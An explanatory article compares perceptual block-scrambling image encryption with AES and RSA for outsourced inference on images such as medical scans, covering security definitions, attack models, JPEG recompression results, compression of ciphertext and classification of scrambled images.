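# Perceptual image encryption compared with standard ciphers such as AES for machine learning on images

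## Two kinds of image encryption and the problem of outsourced inference

Image encryption uses a secret key to make a picture unrecognisable to people without the key. Standard ciphers such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) turn the picture into bytes that look random to both people and software. Perceptual encryption uses a key to scramble the picture's pixels so that nobody should recognise it, but the output is still an image that software can compress, process and classify. The technique grew out of work on sending private pictures through photo-sharing services. Researchers later applied it to outsourced inference, in which someone sends an input to a machine-learning model running on another party's computers.

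A clinic may want a cloud company's neural network to classify a chest scan without revealing the scan to the company. Normally, the clinic encrypts the scan with AES before sending it over the internet, and the company's server decrypts it so that the network can classify it. AES protects the scan from eavesdroppers in transit, but once the server has decrypted it, an employee, an intruder or a faulty backup at the company can expose it. If the clinic keeps the AES key to itself, the company's network cannot classify the encrypted scan.

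### What AES and RSA do to an image

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A greyscale scan of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 of them. Each number usually takes 8 bits (one byte) and runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour photograph has three such grids, for red, green and blue.

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or 16 neighbouring pixels in the greyscale scan. With a 128-bit key, it puts them through ten rounds that substitute bytes, move them around and mix in material from the key. The 16 output bytes have no visible relation to the input, and changing one pixel by a single grey level flips about half of the 128 output bits. Anyone with the same key can reverse the rounds to recover the pixels.

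The scan contains 16,384 such blocks, so the user also needs a rule, called a mode of operation, for encrypting many blocks under one key. The simplest mode encrypts every block separately, so identical blocks give identical output. Because the black background of a chest scan consists of thousands of identical blocks, the outline of the body can remain visible in the ciphertext. Secure modes avoid this. In counter mode, for example, AES encrypts a counter that starts at a fresh value for each image, and the sender combines the output with the pixels. Identical blocks, or identical scans, then produce unrelated ciphertexts.

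Unlike AES, RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, lets people encrypt without a secret key. The owner of an RSA key publishes the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can encrypt with this product, but only someone who knows the primes can feasibly decrypt. RSA keys have to be much longer than AES keys because factoring a number is far easier than trying every key of the same length. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is as strong as a 74-bit key for a cipher like AES.

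RSA is also poorly suited to bulk data. With a 2,048-bit key and a common form of random padding, one operation encrypts at most 190 bytes and outputs 256. The clinic's scan would need about 1,380 operations and would grow by roughly a third. So a sender who uses RSA normally picks a random AES key, encrypts the image with AES and uses RSA only to protect that key, which is 16 or 32 bytes long. Image-processing papers often name "RSA and AES" together as the alternative to their own schemes, although normally only AES encrypts the pixels.

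### What "secure" means for a standard cipher

The same papers often give RSA and AES a shared label that is wrong for at least one of them. *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks* (Sirichotedumrong and Kiya, 2020) calls them "information theory-based encryption". *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) calls them "number theory-based" and credits them with provable security.

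Information-theoretic security, or perfect secrecy, means that the ciphertext gives away nothing about the content of the message even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The one-time pad has it. The sender combines each pixel with its own random key byte, using the bitwise exclusive-or operation, and never uses that byte again:

$$c = p \oplus k$$

Suppose the encrypted pixel $c$ is 140. For each of the 256 possible values of the original pixel $p$, exactly one key byte $k$ gives 140, and all key bytes are equally likely, so an attacker who sees 140 learns nothing about $p$. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949 and also showed that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as there are possible messages. For the clinic's scan, that means 262,144 bytes of fresh key, which the clinic must somehow share with the recipient in advance.

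AES uses a key of 16 to 32 bytes, which is too short to give a whole scan perfect secrecy. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and recognize the correct one because it produces an image of a chest. RSA cannot have perfect secrecy either, because its public modulus determines the secret primes. Both ciphers have computational security, meaning that breaking them would take an infeasible amount of computing.

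"Number theory-based" fits RSA, which rests on the difficulty of factoring, but not AES, which uses some algebra in its rounds but does not depend on any problem in number theory for its security. The phrase "provable security" also needs qualifying, because the proofs are conditional. Good modes of operation are provably secure if AES behaves like a random shuffling of 16-byte blocks, and well-padded RSA is provably secure if inverting RSA is hard. Nobody has proved either condition. They are trusted because capable people have spent decades trying to break the ciphers and publishing what they found.

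Standard ciphers and perceptual encryption differ more in what their designers promise than in their mathematics. For a standard cipher, the promise is indistinguishability, which cryptographers define through a game. The attacker picks two images of the same size, such as a healthy chest and one with a tumour. Someone who holds the key flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result. The attacker may also ask for encryptions of any other images, including the same two again. The cipher passes if no attacker with feasible computing power can guess which image was chosen noticeably more often than half the time.

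Any method that always encrypts the same image in the same way fails this test, because the attacker can have both images encrypted again and compare the results. This is one reason secure modes begin each message with a fresh value. The test covers every property of the image except its size, which AES does not hide. A method that hid the patient's face but showed whether the picture was mostly dark would therefore fail.

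Perceptual encryption does not always hide which of two images was encrypted. A method that only moves pixels around and inverts some of them turns an all-black image into patches of pure black and pure white, whatever the key, so the result is easy to distinguish from an encrypted ordinary scan. This alone does not mean that anyone can recover a scan. Designers of perceptual encryption have a narrower goal, which Kiya and colleagues describe as protecting the visual information that would identify a person, or the time and place of a photograph.

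A large key space only protects against an attacker who tries keys one by one, but researchers in this field often cite the number of possible keys as evidence of security. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya give $96! \cdot 2^{96}$ keys, or about $2^{594}$, for a 2018 scheme by Tanaka, far more than the $2^{256}$ keys of AES-256. The newspaper puzzle that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about $2^{88}$ keys, and readers solve it by hand because each letter's frequency carries over to its replacement. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya reconstructed visible content from images encrypted with Tanaka's scheme without searching for the key.

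As of December 2026, confidence is falling in RSA but not in AES. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of an 896-bit RSA challenge number, which he had found in September with the AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considered 2,048-bit keys beyond the reach of conventional computers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm but urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods such as RSA. Sharma, in *„Ignorieren Sie das nicht“*, reported that the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, after a confidential briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected.

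No public evidence points to a weakness in AES, and the new standards leave it in place. The US National Security Agency's guidance for systems that handle classified data (NSA, 2024) lists AES with 256-bit keys among the quantum-resistant algorithms for every level of classification. The most relevant published attack, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks of its type, but it works on a weakened AES-128 with seven of the ten rounds and requires encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen inputs. The full cipher remains unbroken, but because the joint statement does not clear AES by name, the evidence supports saying only that there is no sign of a weakness.

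An image encrypted with AES can still be exposed if RSA was used to send the AES key. Someone who recorded the traffic and later breaks the RSA key can recover the AES key and decrypt the scan. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a medical scan stays sensitive for decades. Replacing RSA in the connection removes this risk, and a clinic that sends scrambled images over such a connection has the same reason to replace it.

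### Two meanings of "perceptual encryption"

The term has two meanings in the literature, and they set different goals.

In the older sense, perceptual encryption deliberately spoils a picture or film only in part. Shujun Li and colleagues wrote about this kind of encryption for video in 2005. A broadcaster encrypts some of a film's data so that anyone can watch it in poor quality, decide whether it is worth the money, and buy the key that restores the full picture. The seller wants viewers to recognise the content and chooses how much to degrade it.

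In the newer meaning, the one that matters for the clinic, perceptual encryption should hide all visible content while the output stays usable as an image. Kiya and colleagues use the term this way. In their account, the encrypted image is still a bitmap, an ordinary grid of pixel values, so existing image-processing software accepts it directly. The key holder can also decrypt it after some noise has altered the pixels, which is not generally true of an image encrypted with a standard cipher. From here on, "perceptual encryption" has only this meaning.

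A broadcaster loses money only if people can restore the film to a quality worth paying for, but the clinic's encryption may fail if it reveals even a rough outline of an image.

The pixel-wise method that Sirichotedumrong and Kiya describe makes only two simple changes to each pixel. Three key bits determine whether the red, green and blue values $p$ are each replaced by $255 - p$ (the negative-positive transformation), and another part of the key sets the order of the three colours, which has six possibilities. If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 30, and the key inverts red and blue, it becomes 55, 120, 225, and after reordering perhaps 225, 55, 120. Each pixel gets its own key bits, and the whole picture looks like coloured noise. Still, each encrypted pixel depends on only one original pixel, in the same position, and has at most 48 possible values given that pixel. AES in a secure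 mode leaves no such relation for software to use.

Other schemes cut the image into square blocks and also shuffle the blocks, so that the result still compresses well. Authors call encryption learnable when a model can be trained or run on the scrambled images. Some also use the word "encryption" for methods without a secret key. Two of the methods that Sirichotedumrong and Kiya compare, for example, distort the image with a neural network, and the only secret is the network itself. Unlike a standard cipher, a method without a key cannot stay secure once everybody knows how it works.

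### Who holds what, and who might attack

Outsourced inference involves at least two parties. The client, here the clinic, holds the plain image and the key. The provider runs the model, can store everything the client sends, and usually sees the model's answer. The patient has the most to lose but controls neither party. The provider may be two companies, one that trained the model and one that rents out the servers, and a scan that is safe from the server company may not be safe from the company that trained the model.

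The attacks a scheme must withstand depend on how far the client trusts the provider. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya call cloud providers semi-trusted, while Kiya and colleagues count untrusted providers and unauthorised users as the adversaries. Cryptographers distinguish more sharply between honest-but-curious and malicious providers. An honest-but-curious provider runs the agreed model on the agreed input, then studies everything it has received. A malicious provider may also break the agreement, for example by running a different model or sending its own inputs through the clinic's system.

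Cryptographers also sort attackers by the material they have. The attacker always knows the method and lacks only the key.

In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has encrypted images but nothing that links them to their originals. Every provider has at least this much. A provider that serves a clinic for a year may hold thousands of scrambled scans, and it can study public collections of chest X-rays to learn what unscrambled scans generally look like.

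In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some original images and their encrypted versions. A doctor might publish a scan in a journal after the clinic has sent it for classification, or a patient might post one online.

In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses images and obtains their encryptions under the target key. A provider could do this if it wrote the software that encrypts the clinic's scans or could get a test image into the clinic's queue.

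Papers on perceptual encryption do not always keep to these definitions. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya count four attacks as ciphertext-only, but one of them trains a neural network on pairs of plain images and their encrypted versions, which makes it at least a known-plaintext attack. Another uses encrypted images with unrelated plain ones, so the label is correct. A claim that a scheme resists or fails "ciphertext-only attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the researchers ran.

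Kiya and colleagues argue that users of block-wise perceptual encryption need not worry about chosen-plaintext attacks, because the scheme has no public key and the user never discloses the key, so outsiders cannot encrypt images of their choice. This argument is weaker than it looks, because AES has no public key either, yet Anthropic describes the chosen-plaintext setting as the most common assumption in the study of ciphers like AES. Attackers do not need the key if they can get a machine that holds it to encrypt images for them. Whether they can depends on how the clinic has set up its software, not on the design of the cipher.

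The damage from any of these attacks depends on how the client uses its keys. With a common key, the client encrypts every image under the same key, which suits machine learning. In the arrangement that Kiya and colleagues describe, the client encrypts the training images under one key, and a model trained on them then classifies new images encrypted under the same key. But anything an attacker learns about the key from one image applies to all the others, including older ones.

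Kiya and colleagues recommend using a new key for each image to defend against known-plaintext attacks, since a matched pair of original and encrypted images then reveals only a key that the client will never use again. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya also note that if every training and test image can have its own key, nobody needs to manage or share keys. But the model then has to classify images scrambled with keys that were not used in training, which limits how thorough the scrambling can be. Per-image keys also don't protect against an attacker who can work out an image's content from its encrypted version alone.

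One AES key can safely encrypt a very large number of images because each message uses a fresh starting value that makes its encryption different. This value need not be secret. The pixel-wise and block-wise perceptual schemes scramble every image in the same way under the same key.

Researchers give the clinic three different answers. Kiya and colleagues argue that perceptual encryption hides what people would see with almost no extra computation, which makes it a reasonable compromise where full encryption would rule out the service. Critics reply that any structure a classifier can use in a scrambled image is also available to an attacker, so clients should not rely on scrambling to protect anything sensitive. The third answer is to keep AES for sending and storing the scan and have the provider compute on it without being able to read it, either through homomorphic encryption, which allows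 calculation on encrypted data, or inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot look into.

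## Why compression and image processing work on scrambled images and fail on AES ciphertext

All three sides agree that ordinary software can work on a scrambled image but not on AES ciphertext without the key. The main reason is that this software relies on neighbouring pixels having almost the same grey level, as they usually do in a photograph or chest scan, except at edges. A compressor saves space by storing only the small changes from one pixel to the next. A noise filter replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, which makes sense only if the surroundings show the same thing. Block scrambling keeps most neighbouring pixels together, while AES completely destroys the resemblance between them.

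### A ramp of sixteen pixels

NIST, the US standards institute, published AES in 2001 with test messages that programmers could use to check their software. (The 2023 revision of *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* moved the test messages to a website and left the cipher unchanged.) One message is the 16 bytes 00, 11, 22 and so on up to ff in hexadecimal. Read as grey pixels, these bytes form a smooth ramp from black to white, with levels 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255.

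Under the test key, AES turns the ramp into 69 c4 e0 d8 6a 7b 04 30 d8 cd b7 80 70 b4 c5 5a, or in grey levels:

105, 196, 224, 216, 106, 123, 4, 48, 216, 205, 183, 128, 112, 180, 197, 90

The average step between neighbours is now about 59, with no visible pattern. (A long run of random bytes would average 85, but an average over only 16 pixels can fall well short of that.) The negative-positive transformation turns the ramp into 255, 238, 221 and so on down to 0, which is still a ramp in steps of 17.

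A simple compressor could store the original as "start at 0, add 17 fifteen times" and the inverted ramp as "start at 255, subtract 17 fifteen times". In the ciphertext, the differences between neighboring pixels range from −119 to +168. Storing these differences would take more room than storing the pixels, because the difference between two bytes can need nine bits.

The published example also lists the intermediate results, which show where the ramp disappears. AES starts by combining the message with the key. The test key is 00, 01, 02 and so on up to 0f, and the result is 00, 10, 20 and so on up to f0, which is another ramp, in steps of 16. In the first step of its ten rounds, AES then replaces every byte using a fixed table. The levels 0, 16, 32 and 48 become 99, 202, 183 and 4, and the average step jumps to 88.

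Filtering fails on the ciphertext for the same reason. A program can blur a row of pixels by averaging each one with its left and right neighbours. The second pixel of the ramp stays at 17, because the average of 0, 17 and 34 is 17. In the inverted ramp it stays at 238, and undoing the inversion gives 17 again, so blurring the scrambled row and then unscrambling it gives the same result as blurring the original. In the ciphertext, the average of 105, 196 and 224 is 175, and decrypting the averaged values does not give the blurred row.

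### What JPEG does with the ramp

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, works on squares of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each square as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from a flat grey to increasingly fine waves. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern the square contains. JPEG then divides each of these 64 coefficients by a step size and rounds the result. Small coefficients become zero, and zeros take up almost no space. JPEG loses detail in this rounding, and the "quality" setting controls the step sizes.

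A single row of eight pixels $x_0, \dots, x_7$ shows the effect. Apart from the average level, its coefficients are

$$X_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=0}^{7} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{16}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 7,$$

where a higher $k$ means a finer wave. For the first eight pixels of each version of the test message, they come to:

| Row of eight pixels | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | $X_6$ | $X_7$ |
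|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | −110 | 0 | −11 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Ramp after negative-positive transformation | 110 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| AES ciphertext | 147 | −106 | −75 | −25 | −23 | 36 | −60 |

With a step size of 24, only one of the ramp's coefficients is still nonzero after rounding. The inverted ramp has the same coefficients with opposite signs, so it takes the same space to store. In the ciphertext, all seven remain nonzero. JPEG can still shrink the ciphertext by using very large steps, but this discards information needed for decryption.

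### Four steps of block scrambling

The standard way to make an encryption-then-compression (EtC) image is to put a colour image through four steps, each with its own key. Kiya and colleagues describe this method, as does *Encryption-then-Compression Systems using Grayscale-based Image Encryption for JPEG Images* (Chuman, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya, 2018).

1. Cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and move them to positions set by the key. The inside of each block stays as it was, and so does the histogram, the count of how many pixels have each value. The layout of the scene is lost.
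2. Rotate or flip each block. The key chooses among eight orientations. (Four rotations and four ways of flipping would seem to give 16, but turning a block by 180 degrees is the same as flipping it both ways.) Neighbours remain neighbours and the histogram does not change. A quarter turn exchanges horizontal waves for vertical ones.
3. Apply the negative-positive transformation to about half the blocks, chosen by key bits. Steps between neighbours keep their size and change sign. The block's true brightness is lost.
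4. Put the red, green and blue channels of each block in one of six orders. Each channel is as smooth as before, but the block's colours are now wrong.

In a 512 by 512 image cut this way, about 94 per cent of neighbouring pixel pairs are still side by side after scrambling. The other 6 per cent straddled a block border, and JPEG would not have processed most of them together anyway, because it transforms each 8 by 8 square separately.

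*A Reversible Data Hiding Method in Compressible Encrypted Images* (Imaizumi, Izawa and colleagues, 2020) uses the unchanged histogram to let a server without the key write a note, such as a time stamp, into a scrambled image. The server finds the most common pixel value and a value that no pixel has, then shifts every value in between by one, which frees the value next to the most common one. Each pixel with the most common value can then carry one bit, keeping its value for a 0 and changing to the freed value for a 1. After decryption, the owner can read the note and restore the original exactly. This works because moving and turning blocks does not change how many pixels have each value. The method has to leave out the negative-positive transformation and the colour swap, which do change these counts.

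Other operations work only partly. A 3 by 3 blur mixes pixels across the borders of the scrambled blocks, so after decryption it is correct only for the inner 14 by 14 pixels of each block, or 77 per cent of the image. If a service brightens every pixel by 20 levels, the decrypted image has half its blocks 20 levels brighter and the other half 20 levels darker, because the negative-positive transformation reverses the change in those darker blocks.

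### Why the blocks are 16 by 16 pixels

Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels match the squares JPEG works on, but they are usually too small for its colour channels. Before the cosine transform, JPEG converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr. People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so most software then keeps only one value in each colour channel for every 2 by 2 pixels. This is called 4:2:0 subsampling, while 4:4:4 means that every pixel keeps its own colour. With 4:2:0, an 8 by 8 square of colour values covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image.

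If the scrambled blocks were 8 by 8, each of those colour squares would consist of four patches from unrelated places in the picture. The sharp edges between the patches would produce large coefficients and a larger file. Opening the file would also damage the image, because software fills in the missing colour values by interpolating between neighbours, which would blend colours from unrelated patches. With 16 by 16 blocks, each colour square comes from a single place.

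Greyscale variants place the photo's three colour channels side by side as one grey image with three times as many pixels, then apply the first three scrambling steps. JPEG does not subsample a grey image, so the blocks can be as small as 8 by 8 pixels. An image of 512 by 384 pixels then has 9,216 blocks instead of 768. The designers chose this design mainly for security, because many small pieces without colour are harder to put back together.

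The grey image compresses better if the sender converts the photo from red, green and blue to Y, Cb and Cr before scrambling it. The red, green and blue channels look much alike, and JPEG can't exploit that repetition once they lie side by side in a grey picture. Converting to Y, Cb and Cr removes most of it. *Compression Performance of Grayscale-based Image Encryption for Encryption-then-Compression Systems* (Sirichotedumrong, Chuman and Kiya, 2018) compared the two versions on 20 photographs, and the one made from Y, Cb and Cr needed clearly fewer bits for the same quality.

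JPEG normally uses one table of step sizes for brightness and a coarser one for colour. A grey image gets only one table, but two thirds of the scrambled grey image is really colour. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues therefore used the coefficients of 1,338 images to calculate a new table for such mixed images, with steps from 17 for the coarsest pattern to 233 for the finest. With this table, the scrambled images compressed almost as well as plain images with full colour resolution.

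### What happens on Facebook and Twitter

Photo services usually do not store the file that a user uploads. They decode it and compress it again with their own settings. Chuman and colleagues tested what this does to EtC images by uploading 1,338 small photographs, scrambled and unscrambled, to Facebook and Twitter (now X), then downloading, decrypting and comparing them with the originals. They measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

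$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square error}}$$

Higher is better. At 32 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 6 grey levels out of 255. For files uploaded at JPEG quality 90, the averages were:

| Uploaded image | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain image, 4:2:0 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| Plain image, 4:4:4 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| Colour EtC image, 16 by 16 blocks, 4:2:0 | 31.0 | 32.6 |
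| Colour EtC image, 16 by 16 blocks, 4:4:4 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Greyscale EtC image, 8 by 8 blocks | 33.8 | 35.2 |

So the colour scheme loses about one decibel at most. Its worst result came from Facebook with 4:2:0 files, where the decrypted pictures had visible block edges. Facebook decoded the upload to pixels before compressing it again, and interpolating the colour values blended each block with its new neighbours. Twitter recompressed such files without decoding them to pixels, and the loss was much smaller.

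The greyscale scheme beat even the unencrypted photos, partly because the service kept more data from the scrambled versions. The service discards colour detail from a normal photo but cannot do this to an image it treats as greyscale, so the scrambled version keeps three values per pixel, compared with one and a half for the plain one. The comparison holds the upload quality fixed, but not the size of the file that the service stores.

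Resizing damages scrambled images because the scrambled blocks shrink too and no longer line up with JPEG's 8 by 8 grid, so each square of the grid again mixes pixels from different places. Chuman and colleagues kept their uploads below the sizes at which services shrank images, which in 2018 were 2,048 by 2,048 pixels for Facebook's high-quality setting and 4,096 by 4,096 for Twitter. Because the greyscale scheme triples the number of pixels, the largest photo it could send intact was about 1.4 megapixels through Facebook and 5.6 through Twitter. An ordinary 12-megapixel phone photo would have been too large for both. The services may have changed these limits since.

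The test did not include AES, but how AES would behave follows from its design. Photo services reject files that are not images, so the sender would first have to store the ciphertext as the pixels of an image. The effect of recompression then depends on the mode of operation.

In counter mode, the sender XORs every pixel with its own key byte. A pixel of 100 and a key byte of 27 give a ciphertext value of 127. If recompression lowers 127 to 126, the pixel decrypts to 101, a change too small to notice. If recompression raises it to 128, all eight bits change and the pixel decrypts to 155, as in a photographic negative. JPEG shifts random-looking pixels by several levels, so the decrypted photo is full of speckle. In cipher block chaining, one wrong bit turns a group of 16 pixels into noise. Kiya and colleagues' claim that noise makes standard ciphertext impossible to decrypt is therefore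 right for cipher block chaining but too general.

Modern protocols also attach a short authentication tag to the ciphertext, and the receiving software rejects the file if even one bit has changed. This is an advantage for a medical scan because it exposes tampering. An encryption-then-compression (EtC) image that still decrypts properly after Facebook recompresses it will also decrypt without warning after someone swaps or alters a few of its blocks.

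The closest recent measurement, in *FlowCrypt* (Yang, Ping and Xu, 2025), is of a conventional image cipher rather than AES or EtC images. The cipher uses a chaotic map, a formula whose output changes completely with tiny changes in its input. After JPEG compression, its decrypted images had a PSNR of 7.97 decibels at every quality setting from 50 to 90, a typical error of about 100 grey levels. The result was the same after cropping a tenth of the image or adding noise. When a cipher spreads each pixel's influence over the whole picture, damage to any part of the encrypted image affects the whole decrypted picture.

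Yang and colleagues' own method, a neural network trained to withstand simulated JPEG compression, recovered images at 27 to 30 decibels. Oddly, its results were better at quality 50 than at quality 90, so it seems to have adapted to the particular damage simulated in training. Chuman and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison with two other ciphers that produce images but were not designed for JPEG, and the decrypted pictures were badly degraded after compression at quality 90.

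### Compressing first and encrypting afterwards

The sender can avoid all these difficulties by compressing the image before encrypting it. JPEG, or a lossless format for a scan that must stay exact, removes the redundancy while the pixels are still readable, and AES then encrypts the shorter file. The ciphertext is only a few dozen bytes longer than the compressed file. Kang and Liu (2014) explain in *Compressing Encrypted Data and Permutation Cipher* that, in theory, no system can reach a given quality with perfect secrecy using fewer bits or a shorter key than compression followed by encryption with a one-time pad.

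A clinic that wants to store scans in the cloud or send them to a colleague should therefore compress them first and then encrypt them. This gives the best compression and the full protection of AES, and nobody in between needs to read the images. The drawback appears only when a service in between has to process an image, for example to recompress it or make a thumbnail. The service must then decrypt the image first, so the user would have to hand over the key.

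### Compressing ciphertext without the key

*On Compressing Encrypted Data without the Encryption Key* (Johnson, Wagner and Ramchandran, 2004) showed that well-encrypted data can in principle be compressed without the key, which most engineers had long thought impossible. The paper considers a stream cipher, which combines each bit of the message with one bit of a long keystream, as AES in counter mode does. The ciphertext looks random to anyone without the keystream. But if the message is mostly zeros, the ciphertext differs from the keystream in only a few places, and the receiver has the keystream.

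A small version of their example uses messages of three bits, at most one of which is a 1. There are four such messages, so two bits should be enough. The compressor sees only the ciphertext and sorts the eight possible ciphertexts into four pairs of opposites:

{000, 111}, {001, 110}, {010, 101}, {100, 011}

The compressor sends the number of the pair, which takes two bits instead of three. Suppose the message is 010 and the keystream is 110, so the ciphertext is 100. The receiver learns from the pair number that the ciphertext is either 100 or 011. The ciphertext must differ from the keystream in at most one place, so it is 100. Combining it with the keystream gives back 010. The compressor learns nothing about the message.

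In general, the ciphertext can shrink to the same size as the compressed message, because once the keystream is known, the only uncertainty left is about the message itself. In the notation of information theory, with message $X$, keystream $K$ and ciphertext $Y = X \oplus K$,

$$H(Y \mid K) = H(X),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits that a source of data really needs. The theorem behind this, by David Slepian and Jack Wolf, dates from the 1970s.

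The method requires more of the receiver than JPEG does, because the decoder needs the key and must decompress and decrypt in one operation. The decoder has a small chance of choosing the wrong message, which falls as the blocks get longer. The codes that provably reach the theoretical compression limit may take exponential time to decode, although Johnson and colleagues point to practical codes that come close when the data are independent bits. The compressor must also be told how compressible the message is, since it cannot measure this on the ciphertext.

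Their approach does not carry over directly to modes in which the message goes through the AES rounds, because no simple relation then connects key and ciphertext. Klinc, Hazay and colleagues (2010), in *On Compression of Data Encrypted with Block Ciphers*, found a way around this for cipher block chaining. In that mode the sender combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

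$$Y_i = \text{AES}_K(X_i \oplus Y_{i-1})$$

The compressor sends the last ciphertext block in full and shortened versions of all the others. The receiver first decrypts the last block with the key, which gives $X_n \oplus Y_{n-1}$, where $X_n$ is the last message block and $Y_{n-1}$ is the previous ciphertext block. If $X_n$ is mostly zeros, this result is nearly the same as $Y_{n-1}$, and the receiver can combine it with the shortened version of $Y_{n-1}$ to recover that block exactly. The receiver then computes $X_n$ and repeats the process one block back. Klinc and colleagues proved that the compression does not weaken the encryption.

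The savings are modest because AES blocks are short. Compression can halve the ciphertext with no more than one failure in 1,000 blocks only if at most 2.6 per cent of the message bits are ones. An ideal compressor would reduce such a message to about 17 per cent of its size. With a hypothetical cipher that had 1,024-bit blocks instead of AES's 128-bit blocks, the share of ones could rise to 5.8 per cent.

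None of this lets a photo service apply ordinary JPEG to ciphertext. The service would have to run a special compressor, and no browser could open the stored file as an image. The proofs also assume that symbols are independent, whereas the redundancy of a photo lies in the dependence between neighbouring pixels. The main obstacle is that JPEG saves most of its space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and there is no way to tell from random bits which ones carry that detail. More elaborate versions of the technique can narrow the gap. *On Compression of Encrypted Video* (Schonberg, Yeo and colleagues, 2007) applies the technique to video and also describes traditional compression as ineffective after encryption.

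Kang and Liu instead changed the cipher so that an ordinary compressor would work. Their cipher only shuffles the positions of the symbols in a message, in an order set by the key. If the symbols are independent, a shuffled message has the same statistics as the original, and a normal lossy compressor does equally well on both. The cipher mainly leaks the histogram. For a greyscale scan of 262,144 pixels, by their formula, this leak is at most about 4,600 bits, or 0.2 per cent of the image data.

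Kang and Liu's proof is the closest the theory comes to justifying block scrambling, but it does not cover real images. JPEG needs neighbouring pixels to stay together, so EtC schemes shuffle whole blocks instead of individual pixels. An attacker can then analyse anything inside a block that the other encryption steps do not hide. The proof also requires a key slightly longer than the compressed file, whereas EtC schemes generate their shuffling from a short key and often use the same key for many images.

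### The exception: electronic codebook mode

Electronic codebook mode, the simplest way to use AES, does leave a visible trace of the picture, because equal groups of 16 pixels give equal ciphertext. If the ramp from the AES standard occurred a hundred times in an image, its ciphertext, which begins 69 c4 e0, would also occur a hundred times. A general-purpose compressor such as zip could store the repeated bytes once and refer back to them.

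The clinic's scan is 512 pixels wide, so exactly 32 groups fit in a row. The all-black groups therefore start at the same positions in each row, and the background becomes vertical stripes around an area of noise where the body is. JPEG can compress the stripes fairly well because they do not change from top to bottom, but its rounding errors make each group decrypt to garbage.

Beyond removing exact repeats, a compressor can gain little from ciphertext made in electronic codebook mode. Klinc and colleagues proved that a compressor for this mode that works with any secure block cipher can do no better than brute force, where the receiver tries likely messages or possible ciphertexts until one fits. This is practical only if there are few possibilities. For example, if each block could hold only one of 1,000 known values, the compressor could cut every ciphertext block from 128 bits to 40,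 and the receiver would encrypt all 1,000 candidates and pick the match.

After block scrambling, blocks that resembled each other still do, apart from rotation, inversion and swapped colours. In electronic codebook mode, two groups of pixels have matching ciphertexts only if they are identical, and a difference of one grey level in one pixel removes any resemblance. This mode therefore leaks a lot in drawings, screenshots and scans with an artificially blank background, but little in photographs, where sensor noise makes almost every group of 16 pixels unique.

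## Why a classifier can learn from scrambled images and not from AES ciphertext

JPEG can shrink a scrambled image only if most neighbouring pixels stay together. Many classifiers don't need this because they compare whole images with one another, and two similar chest scans remain similar after the clinic rearranges the pixels of both in the same way.

### Older classifiers compare images by distance or inner product

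These classifiers treat an image as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per pixel. To compare two images $x$ and $y$, they calculate either the distance, which depends on the differences between pixels in the same position, or the inner product, which multiplies those pixels and adds up the results.

Take two images of three pixels each, $x = (200, 120, 30)$ and $y = (190, 100, 60)$. Their squared distance is $10^2 + 20^2 + 30^2 = 1{,}400$, and their inner product is $38{,}000 + 12{,}000 + 1{,}800 = 51{,}800$. If the key swaps the second and third pixels, the images become $(200, 30, 120)$ and $(190, 60, 100)$. Both sums contain the same terms in a different order, so they are still 1,400 and 51,800.

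In matrix notation, the swap multiplies each vector by a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{x} = Qx$$

The transposed matrix $Q^\top$ moves the pixels back, so $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Therefore

$$\hat{x}^\top \hat{y} = x^\top Q^\top Q\, y = x^\top y, \qquad \|\hat{x} - \hat{y}\|^2 = \|x - y\|^2.$$

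Kawamura, Kinoshita and colleagues (2020) applied this result to block scrambling in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Scheme Using EtC Images*. Moving, rotating and flipping blocks only changes the positions of pixels, so one permutation matrix describes all three steps. For the clinic's scan, the matrix would have 262,144 rows.

The result holds only if both images are scrambled with the same key. If the clinic swaps two pixels of $x$ but leaves $y$ unchanged, the squared distance between them rises from 1,400 to 8,600, and they no longer look similar to a classifier.

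The nearest-neighbour method labels a new image by finding the most similar training images and taking a vote among their labels. Scrambling leaves the distances between images unchanged, so the method finds the same neighbours and gives the same label.

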